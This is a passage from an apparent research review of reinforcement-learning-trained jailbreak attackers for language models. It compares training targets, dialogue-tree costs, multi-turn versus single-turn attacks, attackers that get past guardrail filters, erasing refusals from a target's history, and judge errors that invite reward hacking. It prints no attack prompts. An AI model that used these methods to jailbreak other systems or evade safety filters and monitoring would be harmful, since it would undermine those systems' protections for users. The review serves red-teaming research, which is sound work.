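Feng and colleagues came closest to the comparison that Bullwinkel and colleagues left out. They trained two 3B attackers against Llama-3.2-3B and again against the more resistant Llama-3.1-8B, then averaged the success rates over three test targets:

| Attacker | Goals | Trained against the 3B target | Trained against the 8B target |
|---|---|---|---|
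| Qwen2.5-3B | AdvBench | 67.5% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 54.5% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AdvBench | 60.9% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 53.0% | 65.8% |

The stronger training target gave better results in all four rows, by 11.5 to 18.7 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that training against a better-defended model produces a more capable attacker, but two other differences between the runs weaken this conclusion.

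Llama-3.1-8B was also one of the three test targets, so the attackers trained against it were tested partly on a familiar model. For the Qwen attacker, the paper reports enough detail to check how much this could matter. After training against the 8B target, it achieved 69.8% of HarmBench goals on that target and an average of 74.9% on the other two. Its counterpart averaged 54.5% over all three. To match 74.9% on the other two, the counterpart would need to have scored only about 14% on Llama-3.1-8B, which seems unlikely. On AdvBench the same calculation gives 44%, which is harder to rule out.

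The second difference is more serious. The trainers used groups of 28 attack scripts per goal with the 8B target, but only 8 with the 3B target. A larger group gives GRPO a steadier comparison and is more likely to contain both successes and failures. When Guo and colleagues raised DialTree's group size from 8 to 32 without changing the training target, its success rate on Mistral-7B rose from 71.5% to 86.5%. That 15-point gain is about as large as the differences in the table, so group size could account for much of the apparent effect of the training target. A run with matched group sizes would not take much compute, since a 3B attacker took about 12 hours to train on four H100 processors.

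*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from NVIDIA, also varied the training target, but its purpose was to build an attacker that could handle kinds of goals absent from its training, including some that content-safety classifiers rarely cover. The attacker, based on Qwen3-8B, receives a goal in ordinary language and writes a single message. The researchers trained versions against Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and the much larger Mixtral-8x22B, then tested them on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

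On familiar kinds of goal, attackers trained against other models did worse on Gemma-3-12B than on Qwen3-8B, but this did not seem to hold for unfamiliar kinds. The version that did best in validation scored 85% on familiar kinds, compared with 33.9% for the untrained model, and 29.4% on unfamiliar kinds, compared with 20.9%. The best version trained against Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the three training targets, scored 37.8% on unfamiliar kinds.

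This is weak evidence that a small target is good enough. Qwen3-8B was also the attacker's base model and one of the two test targets, which may have favoured the attacker trained against it. In some runs the training target also acted as the judge, so changing the target could change the reward as well. This setup generally worked better than a fixed judge. The results do show that transfer to new targets and transfer to new kinds of goal are separate abilities, and that an attacker can be good at one and poor at the other.

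### Reusing the attacks themselves

In the experiments discussed so far, the attackers wrote new messages for each target. A tester can also save the attacks that worked on a weak model and send the same text to a stronger one. This takes less compute, but it doesn't measure how well the attacker can adjust to the stronger model.

*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) took 15 prompts that had caused errors in Llama 3.1 8B and sent them to Llama 3.3 70B. A preliminary manual review found that a "substantial fraction" also caused errors in the larger model, and the paper presents this as evidence of general weaknesses. The paper doesn't report the rate, which 15 prompts could only estimate roughly. For example, 10 successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 88%.

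The study also differs from the attacks discussed here because its failures are mostly errors in reasoning, formatting and tool use. For instance, one prompt demands both exactly three sentences and a detailed explanation, and a more capable model can fail on such a contradiction too. The 70B model was also the main attacker, so it had written many of the prompts that it later received as a target. To show transfer, the test would need to include the unaltered prompts and measure how often the 70B model fails without any attack.

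In a more careful measurement of reuse, Feng and colleagues found that of the SEMA scripts that had succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B, 91.1% also succeeded on GPT-4.1-mini with AdvBench goals, and 87.6% with HarmBench goals. Without any selection, SEMA's scripts succeeded on GPT-4.1-mini 83.3% and 79.8% of the time, so trying them on the weaker model first added only 7.8 points in each case. For ADV-LLM, only 10% of the AdvBench attacks that worked on Llama-3.1-8B also worked on GPT-4.1-mini, so a tester who relied on reuse would have badly underestimated how vulnerable GPT-4.1-mini is.

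### Weak attackers

A weak training target limits what an attacker can practise on, which is a separate problem from a weak attacker's limited ability to use that practice. The largest study of attacker strength, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025), tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets but did not train any of the attackers with reinforcement learning. Each attacker followed written instructions for four existing attack methods, three single-turn and one multi-turn.

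Many models refuse to write attacks, which would have made them look incompetent, so Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals of 22 open models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples. They then counted how many of 50 HarmBench goals each attacker achieved with its best method, allowing up to 25 attempts per goal. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

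More capable attackers did better on average, and more capable targets were harder to attack. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The study describes this with a curve. For an attacker with score *a* and a target with score *t*, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the median curve across targets is

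$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62. The curve predicts that such an attacker achieves 68% of the goals against a target that scores 0.40, 31% against one that also scores 0.62, and 9% against one that scores 0.80.

Small models would soon be useless for testing frontier models if this curve applied to every attacker, but DialTree's results suggest that it does not. With illustrative scores of 0.45 for a small attacker and 0.85 for a strong target, the curve predicts success on less than 2% of goals, even with 25 attempts at each. DialTree's 8B attacker achieved 71% on Claude 4 Sonnet in one attempt. These figures are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different judges and Panfilov and colleagues gave every target an extra safety instruction. Guo and colleagues' own baseline avoids these differences.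 Before training, the same 8B model achieved 1.5% with the same target, goals and judge.

Panfilov and colleagues had already noted that their framework may not capture a weak model that becomes a much stronger attacker through training, because a general test score would miss the improvement. They considered this a limited concern at the time because earlier trained attackers had often transferred poorly to newer targets. DialTree is a clear counterexample on the models of 2025, so the capability gap is better read as a trend for attackers that work from instructions alone.

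Training a model to attack raised its success rate, but removing its refusals did not. Bullwinkel and colleagues' 14B base model achieved 60% of HarmBench goals on GPT-4.1 over several turns. A version with its refusals removed achieved 55%, while AdvGRPO training raised the base model's rate to 91%.

The size of the attacker still matters after training. When Guo and colleagues replaced DialTree's 8B attacker with a 3B one in a smaller version of the experiment, keeping the same training target, the success rate fell from 77.5% to 59% on GPT-4o, from 71.5% to 61.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 86.5% to 73% on Mistral-7B. Feng and colleagues found a smaller effect. With Llama-3.1-8B as the training target, moving from a 3B to a 14B Qwen attacker raised the average success rate from 79% to 84.6% on AdvBench and from 73.1% to 77.1% on HarmBench. But their 7B Qwen attacker did worse than the 3B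 one on both, at 72.9% and 70%. Differences of a few points between single training runs are therefore poor evidence about the effect of size or anything else the researchers varied.

General test scores also don't reliably show how well a model resists attacks. Four early Llama models withstood attacks far better than their MMLU-Pro scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the models' safety training was responsible, since Llama 2 was known for refusing too much and Llama-3-8B appears to have been trained on attacks. A developer who chooses a "strong" training target by its benchmark scores may therefore get one that is easy to attack.

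### What a weak target cannot teach

An attacker cannot learn to avoid a defence that never costs it any reward. Guardrails, the separate filters that many deployed systems use to screen messages, are the plainest example. DialTree's training target had none. Guo and colleagues later added one to each of three test targets and counted an attack as successful only if the filter passed both the attacker's message and the target's reply. The table gives the success rate with the filter, the rate without it, and the first as a share of the second:

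| Target and guardrail | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Guard 3 | 20% of goals, down from 51% (39% kept) | 76.5%, down from 81.5% (94% kept) |
| Gemma-2-9B with ShieldGemma | 37.5%, down from 50.5% (74% kept) | 61.5%, down from 83% (74% kept) |
| GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-oss-safeguard | 45%, down from 53.5% (84% kept) | 85.5%, down from 90% (95% kept) |

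The attacker often got past all three filters, although it had not been trained against any of them. Reinforcement learning greatly increased the share of successful attacks that Llama Guard missed. This is surprising because the reward model was a smaller classifier that had learned from Llama Guard 3, and it rewarded the attacker for replies it flagged as harmful. The reason may be that the reward model also received the attacker's goal, which makes the purpose of an innocent-looking exchange obvious, whereas a deployed filter has to work without that information.

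This accidental skill did not extend to ShieldGemma, which stopped about a quarter of the successful attacks both before and after reinforcement learning against an unguarded target. Training with the filter in place might have helped, but Guo and colleagues did not try it. They also did not test systems that track suspicious behaviour across many conversations or block an account after repeated violations. An attacker trained on an unprotected model is not penalised for failed attempts, so training gives it no incentive to limit them.

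A weak target may also lack the knowledge that a dangerous answer requires. A 1B model can give a vague or wrong answer that still sounds forbidden and earns the attacker the reward. Training then gives the attacker little incentive to press for the accurate detail that would make a more capable model's answer dangerous. DialTree's limit of 150 tokens per reply worsens this problem because it leaves any target little room for detail.

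There is also a good argument for weak targets, since GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. If DialTree's attacker had been trained against Claude 4 Sonnet, it would have started with a success rate of 1.5%. With 32 independent conversations per goal and a reward model that agreed with the test judge, at least 0.985<sup>32</sup>, or 62%, of the groups would have contained no success. A weaker target provides successes from the start, but the attacker may later succeed in nearly every conversation, which also leaves it little to learn from. It would make sense to start with an easy target and move to harder ones as the attacker improves.

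### An experiment that varies only the training target

To find out how much the training target matters, researchers would have to train attackers with the same method against several targets and run the same tests on each attacker. All the attackers should start from the same model after the same supervised stage, and the training goals, reward model, group size and number of conversations should stay fixed. These settings can matter as much as the target does. In Guo and colleagues' smaller experiments, raising the number of training goals from 200 to 500 lowered the success rate on GPT-4o from 77.5% to 51%.

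The training targets should vary independently in capability and resistance. Researchers could use a small and a large model from the same family, each in an easy and a resistant version. They could give the small model extra safety training and partly undo the large model's safety training, using a milder form of the fine-tuning that Panfilov and colleagues used on their attackers. The large model would still have to refuse sometimes to provide a training signal. Three further conditions would be useful: a target with a guardrail, a mixture of targets, and a sequence of targets from easy to hard. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training against a varied pool of models to improve transfer.

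The test targets should come from model families not used in training, and some should have types of guardrails that the attackers have not encountered. The targets should also be current, because the newest ones in the experiments above date from 2025 and the success rates may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026.

Each condition needs several training runs because success rates vary widely between runs of the same training method. Judging by the spread across DialTree's five runs, researchers would need about 6 runs per training target for tests on GPT-4o, and about 19 for tests on Grok-4, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points at the 5% significance level. Averaging over several test targets should reduce these numbers, provided that a run that does badly on one target does not do badly on all of them.

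If attackers trained against the small, easy model matched the others on every test, developers could continue to train cheaply and have more confidence in a low success rate. If these attackers fell behind only on resistant or guarded systems, cheap training would still be useful for finding failures, but a low success rate on such a system would be weak evidence that it is safe. If the target's resistance mattered and its capability did not, developers could train against small models with unusually strong defences, which would cost far less than using a frontier model.

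## What dialogue trees cost and what they add

Training an attacker takes many attempts at every goal, and each multi-turn attempt takes several replies from the target. The simplest way to measure this work is to count queries, where a query is one request to the target for one reply. A dialogue tree can need far fewer or far more queries than separate conversations, depending on its shape.

### Counting the queries

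Suppose a trainer wants 32 five-turn conversations about one goal, no conversation ends early, and every message passes the format and topic checks. Running the conversations separately takes 32 × 5 = 160 queries. A tree with two branches per turn also produces 32 conversations, but it takes only 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 queries because the conversations share their early turns.

DialTree's main experiment splits each conversation into four branches at every turn and keeps at most 32 conversations after each turn. If the trainer drops the surplus before the target replies, each goal takes 4 + 16 + 32 + 32 + 32 = 116 queries to the target. If the trainer drops it afterwards, the target also replies in the discarded branches, and the total is 4 + 16 + 64 + 128 + 128 = 340.

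The main text of Guo and colleagues describes the order that uses more queries, in which the target answers every candidate message before the random draw. Their algorithm listing omits the limit of 32, and without that limit the count could reach 1,364 queries per goal. They do not report how many queries training took. The best estimate of the maximum is 340 per goal, and the actual number was presumably lower because successes and failed checks end many branches early.

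Training passes through 500 goals ten times, which multiplies each count by 5,000:

| Design | Queries per goal | Queries per conversation kept | Queries in the whole training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 separate conversations | 160 | 5.0 | 800,000 |
| Two branches per turn | 62 | 1.9 | 310,000 |
| Four branches, surplus dropped before the reply | 116 | 3.6 | 580,000 |
| Four branches, surplus dropped after the reply | 340 | 10.6 | 1,700,000 |

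Providers of commercial models charge by the token, and each query includes the whole conversation so far. If the attacker's messages average 100 tokens and the replies use DialTree's full allowance of 150, then 1.7 million queries would use about 1.47 billion input tokens and 255 million output tokens. At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, one training run would cost about $5,500. In their tests, Guo and colleagues allowed targets that reason before answering up to 1,200 tokens per reply. At that length, the same run would cost about $23,000, and five runs with different random seeds would cost more than $115,000.

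Provider restrictions are an obstacle as well as cost. Guo and colleagues limited the number of queries in their tests partly because providers may enforce quotas or block clients who repeatedly trigger safety violations. A training run would send hundreds of thousands of such requests. Using a small target model that runs locally avoids both the per-token fees and the risk of losing an account.

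Once trained, the attacker needed an average of 2.79 queries per goal across ten targets, while PAIR and TAP, two methods that prompt a model to refine single messages, needed about 40. At that rate, it would have to work through roughly 46,000 goals to save as many queries as the 1.7 million used in training. Training it still makes sense because the training queries go to a model that costs almost nothing to run, while the test queries go to expensive ones.

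### What DialTree's ablations show

An ablation removes one part of a method to measure how much that part contributes. Guo and colleagues ran theirs in a smaller setup, with 200 training goals and two branches per turn. The table combines several of their results on three targets and adds the attacker's success rate before reinforcement learning:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
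|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 51% | 58% | 50.5% | 53.2% |
| Tree without format or topic pruning | 47% | 69.5% | 37% | 51.2% |
| Tree with topic pruning only | 62.5% | 75.5% | 58.5% | 65.5% |
| Tree with format pruning only | 61.5% | 83% | 63.5% | 69.3% |
| Separate conversations (plain GRPO) with both kinds of pruning | 59% | 81% | 59% | 66.3% |
| Tree with both kinds of pruning | 71.5% | 86.5% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

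Branching adds 9.8 points to plain GRPO, and removing both kinds of pruning lowers the score by 25. Without pruning, the attacker trained with the tree was no better on average than before reinforcement learning, so most of the benefit depends on keeping malformed and irrelevant conversations out of the training data. Removing only format pruning lowers the score by 10.7 points, and removing only topic pruning lowers it by 6.8. These sum to 17.5, well short of 25, so each kind of pruning seems to partly compensate when the other is removed.

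On a wider set of ten targets, the tree's average advantage over plain GRPO is about 8.5 points. It ranges from zero on Gemini 2.0 Flash to 16.5 points on Grok-4, the target on which repeated training runs differed most. Each figure comes from one training run per method. Across the five targets for which the spread between runs is known, the standard deviation averages 6.3 points, so the difference between two single runs on one target would have a standard deviation of about 9 points from chance alone. Averaging over ten targets reduces this variation only if chance affects a run differently on different targets. The gain from branching is therefore plausible but far from certain, while chance is a much less likely explanation for the loss from removing pruning.

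The comparison may also understate what the tree contributes. Guo and colleagues gave both methods identical settings. If those settings included 32 conversations per goal, plain GRPO could use up to 160 queries and the two-branch tree only 62. In the main experiment, the tree has the larger query budget, because its 340 queries would be enough for 68 separate five-turn conversations. The published results don't show whether four branches would still beat plain GRPO with a group of 68.

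Attack success rose as the number of branches went from one to two to four. Guo and colleagues measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which scores how many word sequences the conversations share, so lower scores mean more variety. The score fell from 0.554 with one branch to 0.221 with two and 0.160 with four, then rose to 0.269 with eight, where they noticed more messages with similar meanings. The high score for one branch is odd, because separate conversations should share less text than conversations with the same opening. The scores are averages over the first 100 training steps, so they probably also reflect how quickly each attacker came to rely on one approach. Eight branches would also need up to 840 queries per goal if the target answered every message before the cut.

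**Goals.** More training goals helped at first and then hurt:

| Training goals | Success on Llama-3.1-8B | Success on Mistral-7B | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 64% | 54.5% |
| 200 | 71.5% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| 500 | 68.5% | 83.5% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 65% | 77% | 59.5% |

Guo and colleagues suspect that the additional goals were noisy or uninformative. Their main experiment complicates this explanation. It also used 500 goals, but with four branches, and reached 81.5%, 85% and 86% on the same three targets. Either the wider tree made the larger set of goals useful, or the 51% on GPT-4o came from an unlucky run. Repeating the 500-goal run with several seeds at both widths would show which explanation is right.

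Success rose as conversations lengthened from one turn to five, then declined slightly at seven. With two branches and the limit of 32, seven turns need up to 190 queries per goal, three times as many as five turns. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the late reward, which becomes less informative as conversations grow. The "any turn" rule may add to the problem, since the reward model has two more replies to score and could wrongly flag a harmless one as harmful.

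### More conversations for the same budget

Prefix sharing, in which several conversations share the same opening, is also common outside red-teaming. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train models that answer questions with a search engine. The method, Tree-GRPO, starts with a few complete rollouts, then picks random points inside each one and generates a new ending from each point. A new ending takes on average half as much compute as a complete rollout, because the random point lies on average halfway through.

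If a complete rollout costs *B*, and each of *M* trees gets *E* new endings, the trainer has *M*(1 + *E*) rollouts for a cost of

$$M\left(B + \frac{E\,B}{2}\right)$$

(The formula that Ji and colleagues print leaves out the number of trees in the second term, although their count of rollouts includes it.) Compared with separate rollouts, the same budget therefore buys

$$\frac{1+E}{1+E/2}$$

times as many. With two new endings per tree this is 1.5, the figure that Ji and colleagues give. Two trees with two new endings each provide six rollouts for the price of four. The ratio approaches 2 as the number of endings grows, but then more and more rollouts start the same way and the search covers fewer openings.

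In *R2-Searcher*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) later derived the saving again for another search agent. They calculated that a new ending takes an average of *B*(*D* − 1)/2*D*, where *D* is the number of steps in a full rollout. For five steps this is 0.4*B* rather than 0.5*B*, and two new endings per tree would give 1.67 times as many rollouts. They still put the gain at about 1.5, which is best read as a typical value for small trees. Replacing the tree with separate rollouts modestly lowered their agent's share of exactly correct answers, from 38.1% to 36.5%.

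Tree-GRPO also uses the tree to assign credit. DialTree compares every conversation about a goal with all the others at once. Ji and colleagues compute the GRPO advantage twice, once among the rollouts in the same tree and once among all the rollouts for the task, and add the results. Suppose that two of three rollouts succeed in tree A and none of three in tree B:

| Rollout | Compared with its own tree | Compared with all six | Sum |
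|---|---|---|---|
| Success in tree A | +0.71 | +1.41 | +2.12 |
| Failure in tree A | −1.41 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| Failure in tree B | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The failure in tree A gets three times the penalty of a failure in tree B, because its siblings show that success was possible from that opening. This concentrates the update on the choice that separated success from failure. Each tree holds too few rollouts for comparisons within it to be reliable on their own, so Ji and colleagues keep the wider comparison as well.

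With a 3B model, Tree-GRPO outperformed separate rollouts while using a quarter of the budget. That result comes from tasks with known correct answers. A red-teaming version would use an unreliable judge to compare sibling branches, and a single attack wrongly scored as a success could reverse the advantages across a whole tree.

### Groups that carry no signal

Prefix sharing makes rollouts cheaper, but a rollout is useful only if others in its group had a different outcome. If each of *B* separate rollouts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them end the same way is

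$$p^B + (1-p)^B$$

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Maximizing Rollout Informativeness under a Fixed Budget* to explain why hard tasks waste so much computation. At a success rate of 1%, all the rollouts in a group of 16 fail 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. With 64 rollouts, this still happens 53% of the time. Hu and colleagues write that such tasks stay trapped whatever the budget, which is too strong, since 500 rollouts would almost always include a success. In red-teaming, though, 500 five-turn conversations would take 2,500 queries for one update on one goal. A tree probably makes uniform groups more common than the formula predicts, because conversations with the same opening tend to succeed or fail together.

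DialTree extends every branch and drops the surplus at random. InfoTree, by Hu and colleagues, instead chooses which partial rollouts to extend. It favours points with good results so far, points that it has rarely tried and points where the model's next step is uncertain. If all the rollouts in a tree still have the same outcome, a small predictor estimates whether another, generated with more randomness, is likely to end differently. This step raised the share of trees with mixed outcomes from 58.1% to 76.3% while adding less than 5% more rollouts.

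Hu and colleagues tested InfoTree on mathematics, web search and programming. One risk of using it for red-teaming is that a search for rare successes will also find the judge's rare mistakes. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and the judge marks 2% of failures as successes, about two thirds of the recorded successes are false, and GRPO gives each false success a very large advantage.

### Finding the message that mattered

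Even when outcomes within a group differ, they don't show which message made the difference. This credit assignment problem gets worse in longer conversations, because one late reward has to guide more decisions. Researchers have tried to solve it by scoring every turn, dividing the attacker into levels, and recording why earlier messages failed.

**Scoring every turn.** Belaire et al. and Bullwinkel et al. both reward the attacker after each reply. This assumes that a reply with a higher harm score brings the attacker closer to its goal. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang et al., 2026) tested this assumption on logged conversations from R³, an attacker that works from instructions without training. A judge scored each reply for risk from 0 to 100 and separately recorded whether the attack had succeeded.

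On HarmBench, later turns were two to five times as likely to succeed once a reply scored above 20, but higher scores raised the chance little further. Given one turn that led to later success and one that did not, the score ranked the pair correctly 59% to 70% of the time. On a second, smaller list of tasks, its ranking was about as accurate as chance. Conversations whose best score reached 80 to 100 without a success later succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those whose best score was between 40 and 60.

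This pattern arises partly because R³ keeps a turn only if it beats the best score so far, which leaves a conversation that has reached 90 without success little room to improve. A trained attacker might behave differently, but the result is still a reason to be wary of rewarding every rise in the score, since an attacker could learn to raise it without succeeding. A simpler reward, given once for getting past the refusals and again for success, would fit these data better.

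Belaire and colleagues split the attacker into an upper model that plans and a lower model that writes, an approach called hierarchical reinforcement learning. To teach the lower model which words matter, they blank out one or two tokens of a message at a time and measure how much the judge's score changes. Testing every pair would take too long, so they try only the tokens with the highest attention weights in the judge model. Blanking out ten such tokens singly and in pairs gives 55 altered messages.

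The target never answers these altered messages. The trainer pairs each one with the original reply, which saves queries, but the result only measures how much a word affects the judge's assessment of the exchange, not whether the target would have refused if the word had been missing. The method therefore makes the attacker's training depend even more on the judge.

Belaire and colleagues measured what each level contributed in attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. They label the results "ASR@5", by which they mean success within five turns of one conversation, not within five attempts:

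| Version of the attacker | Success within five turns |
|---|---|
| No training | 2.1% |
| Lower model alone | 31.2% |
| Both models, only the upper one trained | 40.7% |
| Both models, only the lower one trained | 47.0% |
| Both models trained | 75.2% |

In a longer test of up to 30 turns on the same target, the full attacker reached 95% and the lower model alone reached 35%. Better credit assignment may explain only part of this gap, because removing the upper model removes both the planning and half of the trained system.

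**Remembering failures.** R³ changes what the attacker knows. When a turn fails to raise the risk score, the program deletes it from the conversation that the target receives. A separate model notes for the attacker what it tried, why it failed and which directions remain open. The target thus loses the evidence of its own refusal, while the attacker keeps the lesson. An ablation with up to five runs per task separates these effects:

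| Version of R³ | Success in at least one of five runs | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes failed turns and keeps notes | 51.1% | 6,092 |
| Deletes failed turns, keeps only the judge's explanations | 48.3% | 6,277 |
| Deletes failed turns and forgets them | 36.1% | 7,570 |
| Keeps every turn in the conversation | 35.6% | 6,201 |

Deleting a failed turn helped only when the attacker retained the reason for the failure. The percentages average two tests, and results on one of them move in steps of 6.7 points, which implies that it has only 15 tasks. The 15-point gap is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between the top two rows is not.

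Novikova and colleagues have not yet combined these notes with reinforcement learning. In DialTree, a branch gets no information from its siblings until the next weight update, so four branches can make the same mistake at the same turn. Passing on a short note about what has already failed might prevent some of that duplication without extra queries. Deleting turns from the target's history, by contrast, works only when the client controls that history, as it does in many programming interfaces.

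### Several turns or several attempts

All these remedies assume that a long conversation is worth the extra messages. An attacker could instead send the five messages of a five-turn attack as five separate attempts, each with its own chance to succeed.

*MT-JailBench* shows how much the number of chances matters. It runs five existing multi-turn attacks, none of them trained with reinforcement learning in these tests, on 159 HarmBench goals under two budgets. The generous budget follows each attack's original design, with up to 50 interactions per goal. The tight one allows ten interactions, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. On GPT-5, a model from 2025, the results were as follows:

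| Attack | Generous budget | Tight budget | Tight budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Across four targets, the tight budget reduced ActorBreaker's success rate by up to 36 points and barely changed Crescendo's. CoA, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming depend on backtracking or fresh starts, so much of their published success reflects how long they could search. When budgets were equal and three judges had to agree, Crescendo ranked first on three of the four targets, and X-Teaming ranked first on GPT-5.

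Repeating one strategy also compared well with planning several. X-Teaming writes a list of different strategies in advance, while Crescendo follows one strategy and varies only through random sampling. With the other components held fixed, Crescendo's message generator reached high success within the first few runs, and X-Teaming's needed more runs to catch up. The two best generators in the study both adapt to the target's replies, which is some evidence for closed-loop attackers.

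The number of attempts allowed per goal also affects how DialTree compares with its rivals. On four targets, Guo and colleagues found that DialTree led X-Teaming by 40 percentage points with one attempt per goal (85.1% against 44.9%) and by 21 with five (99.5% against 78.9%). Some of that narrowing is inevitable as DialTree approaches 100%, but a developer who can make five attempts has less to gain from DialTree than the 40-point lead suggests.

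These comparisons are between multi-turn attacks. According to Novikova and colleagues, *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem*, a 2025 workshop paper by Yang and colleagues, argues that repeated sampling may explain most of the success of such attacks, without any special power of conversation. Novikova and colleagues reply that R³ beats other multi-turn methods with the same limit of 20 queries per run. On three of six targets, a single run of R³ achieved more HarmBench goals than any rival achieved in five. They also point out that versions of R³ with the same number of retries perform very differently depending on what the attacker remembers.

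This is good evidence that blind repetition is not the whole explanation, but it does not show that the target needs to take part in a conversation. An attacker that remembers its earlier attempts could send one message, read the refusal, and send a better message in a new conversation, where the target has no record of the first. Novikova and colleagues leave the comparison with repeated single messages to future work.

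DialTree's own figures give the argument some support. Its opening messages alone drew a top-scoring harmful reply 26.1% of the time. If every goal were equally hard, five independent openings would succeed with probability 1 − 0.739<sup>5</sup>, or 78%, close to the 81.5% that DialTree averaged with five-turn conversations. Goals differ in difficulty, so the true rate for five openings would be lower, perhaps much lower. But DialTree's training rewarded openings that prepared for later turns, and an attacker trained to succeed with a single message might do better than 26.1%.

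Belaire and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They ran eight attackers, with up to five messages per goal, against targets that received either the full conversation or only the latest message. The attacker saw the full conversation in both cases. On Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the eight attackers did better when the target had no history, including Belaire and colleagues' own, which reached 75.2% without history and 62.5% with it. On GPT-5.4-mini, a reasoning model from 2026, their attacker was the only one that did better with history, and the difference was small (41% against 35%).

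Several of those methods send isolated messages by design, so a target with a memory puts them at a disadvantage. Even so, the results show that context doesn't always help the attacker. Earlier turns can gradually lead a target to comply, but they also give it a record of suspicious requests. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on both the target and the attacker.

Another way to test the value of turns is to remove them from attacks that already work. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim et al., 2025) used fixed rules to rewrite successful multi-turn attacks by human red-teamers, each as a single prompt. The final request evidently does not need a real exchange before it, since the rewritten prompts succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, up to 17.5 points more often than the original conversations. They also used less than half as many tokens on average.

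However, Ha and colleagues tried three formats for each conversation and kept the most harmful result for their combined score, while the original conversation had only one chance. If each try had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time. The human attackers also found these attacks through conversation, by trying something, reading the reply and adjusting. The study shows that a finished multi-turn attack can often be compressed, but an attacker still has to find it, and conversation may be the easiest way to do so.

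### An equal-budget comparison

A decisive experiment would separate the target's memory from the attacker's. Four conditions would be enough:

| Condition | What the target receives | What the attacker reads |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | All earlier turns | All earlier turns |
| Edited conversation | Only the turns that the attacker keeps | All earlier turns, including deleted ones |
| Separate attempts with memory | The latest message only | All earlier messages and replies |
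| Separate attempts without memory | The latest message only | The goal only |

Comparing the conversation to separate attempts with memory would show what the target's accumulated context contributes. Comparing separate attempts with and without memory would show how much the attacker gains from reading replies. The edited conversation would show whether erasing refusals helps a trained attacker as much as it helped R³.

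Each condition needs its own attacker, because an attacker trained for conversation would be handicapped in single messages, and vice versa. All the attackers should start from the same model and train with the same goals, reward model and number of queries to the target model. Plain GRPO would be the safest choice for the main comparison. A separate pair of runs could then compare a dialogue tree with ordinary conversations at the same number of queries, a control missing from Guo and colleagues' ablation.

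Testing should cover a range of budgets, such as 5, 20 and 100 messages per goal, since the ranking may change with the budget. It should also count tokens separately, because the target rereads the history at every turn. With the message lengths assumed earlier, a five-turn conversation uses 3,750 tokens on the target's side, enough for 15 separate single-turn attempts. A developer who pays by the token would want to compare methods by tokens used, while an attacker who fears being blocked after a few messages would want to compare them by messages sent.

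The judge should score the same number of replies in every condition and also assess all the replies to a goal together. A judge that rates each reply alone would miss a dangerous answer spread over several harmless-looking replies. About 300 goals would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 80% at the 5% significance level. Results also vary between training runs, and if they vary as much as DialTree's did on GPT-4o, each condition would need about six runs.

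Dialogue trees would be hard to justify if separate attempts with memory did as well as conversations, since DialTree's tree takes up to 340 queries and a group of 32 single messages takes only 32. Conversations might instead do better only on targets that resist single messages. In that case, a developer could start with separate attempts and save multi-turn training for the goals those attempts fail to achieve.

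## How often judges are wrong when people check them

Nearly every success rate in the previous sections comes from an automatic judge, and many of the studies use two. One is the reward model, which scores replies while the attacker trains, and the other scores the finished attacker's results. DialTree uses the small classifier HarmAug-Guard during training and GPT-4o for the final scoring.

When a judge measures a finished attacker, its mistakes can make the success rate too high or too low, but they don't change how the attacker behaves. A reward model's mistakes can change the attacker's behavior, because training makes the attacker more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the reward model flags a certain kind of harmless reply as harmful, the attacker may learn to elicit that kind of reply. Its reward then rises although it gets no better at its task, which is called reward hacking.

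Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The false-positive rate *f* is the share of harmless replies that it flags as harmful, and the miss rate *m* is the share of harmful replies that it passes as harmless. If a share *t* of the replies is really harmful, the judge reports

$$\text{reported rate} = t\,(1-m) + (1-t)\,f$$

With both error rates at 10%, a true rate of 5% becomes 14%, and a true rate of 95% becomes 86%.

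### More replies, more false successes

Under DialTree's "any turn" rule, a single mistake by the judge is enough for a false success. With five attempts at a goal and five turns in each, the judge, GPT-4o, scores up to 25 replies. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>25</sup>) of recording a false success across 25 harmless replies.

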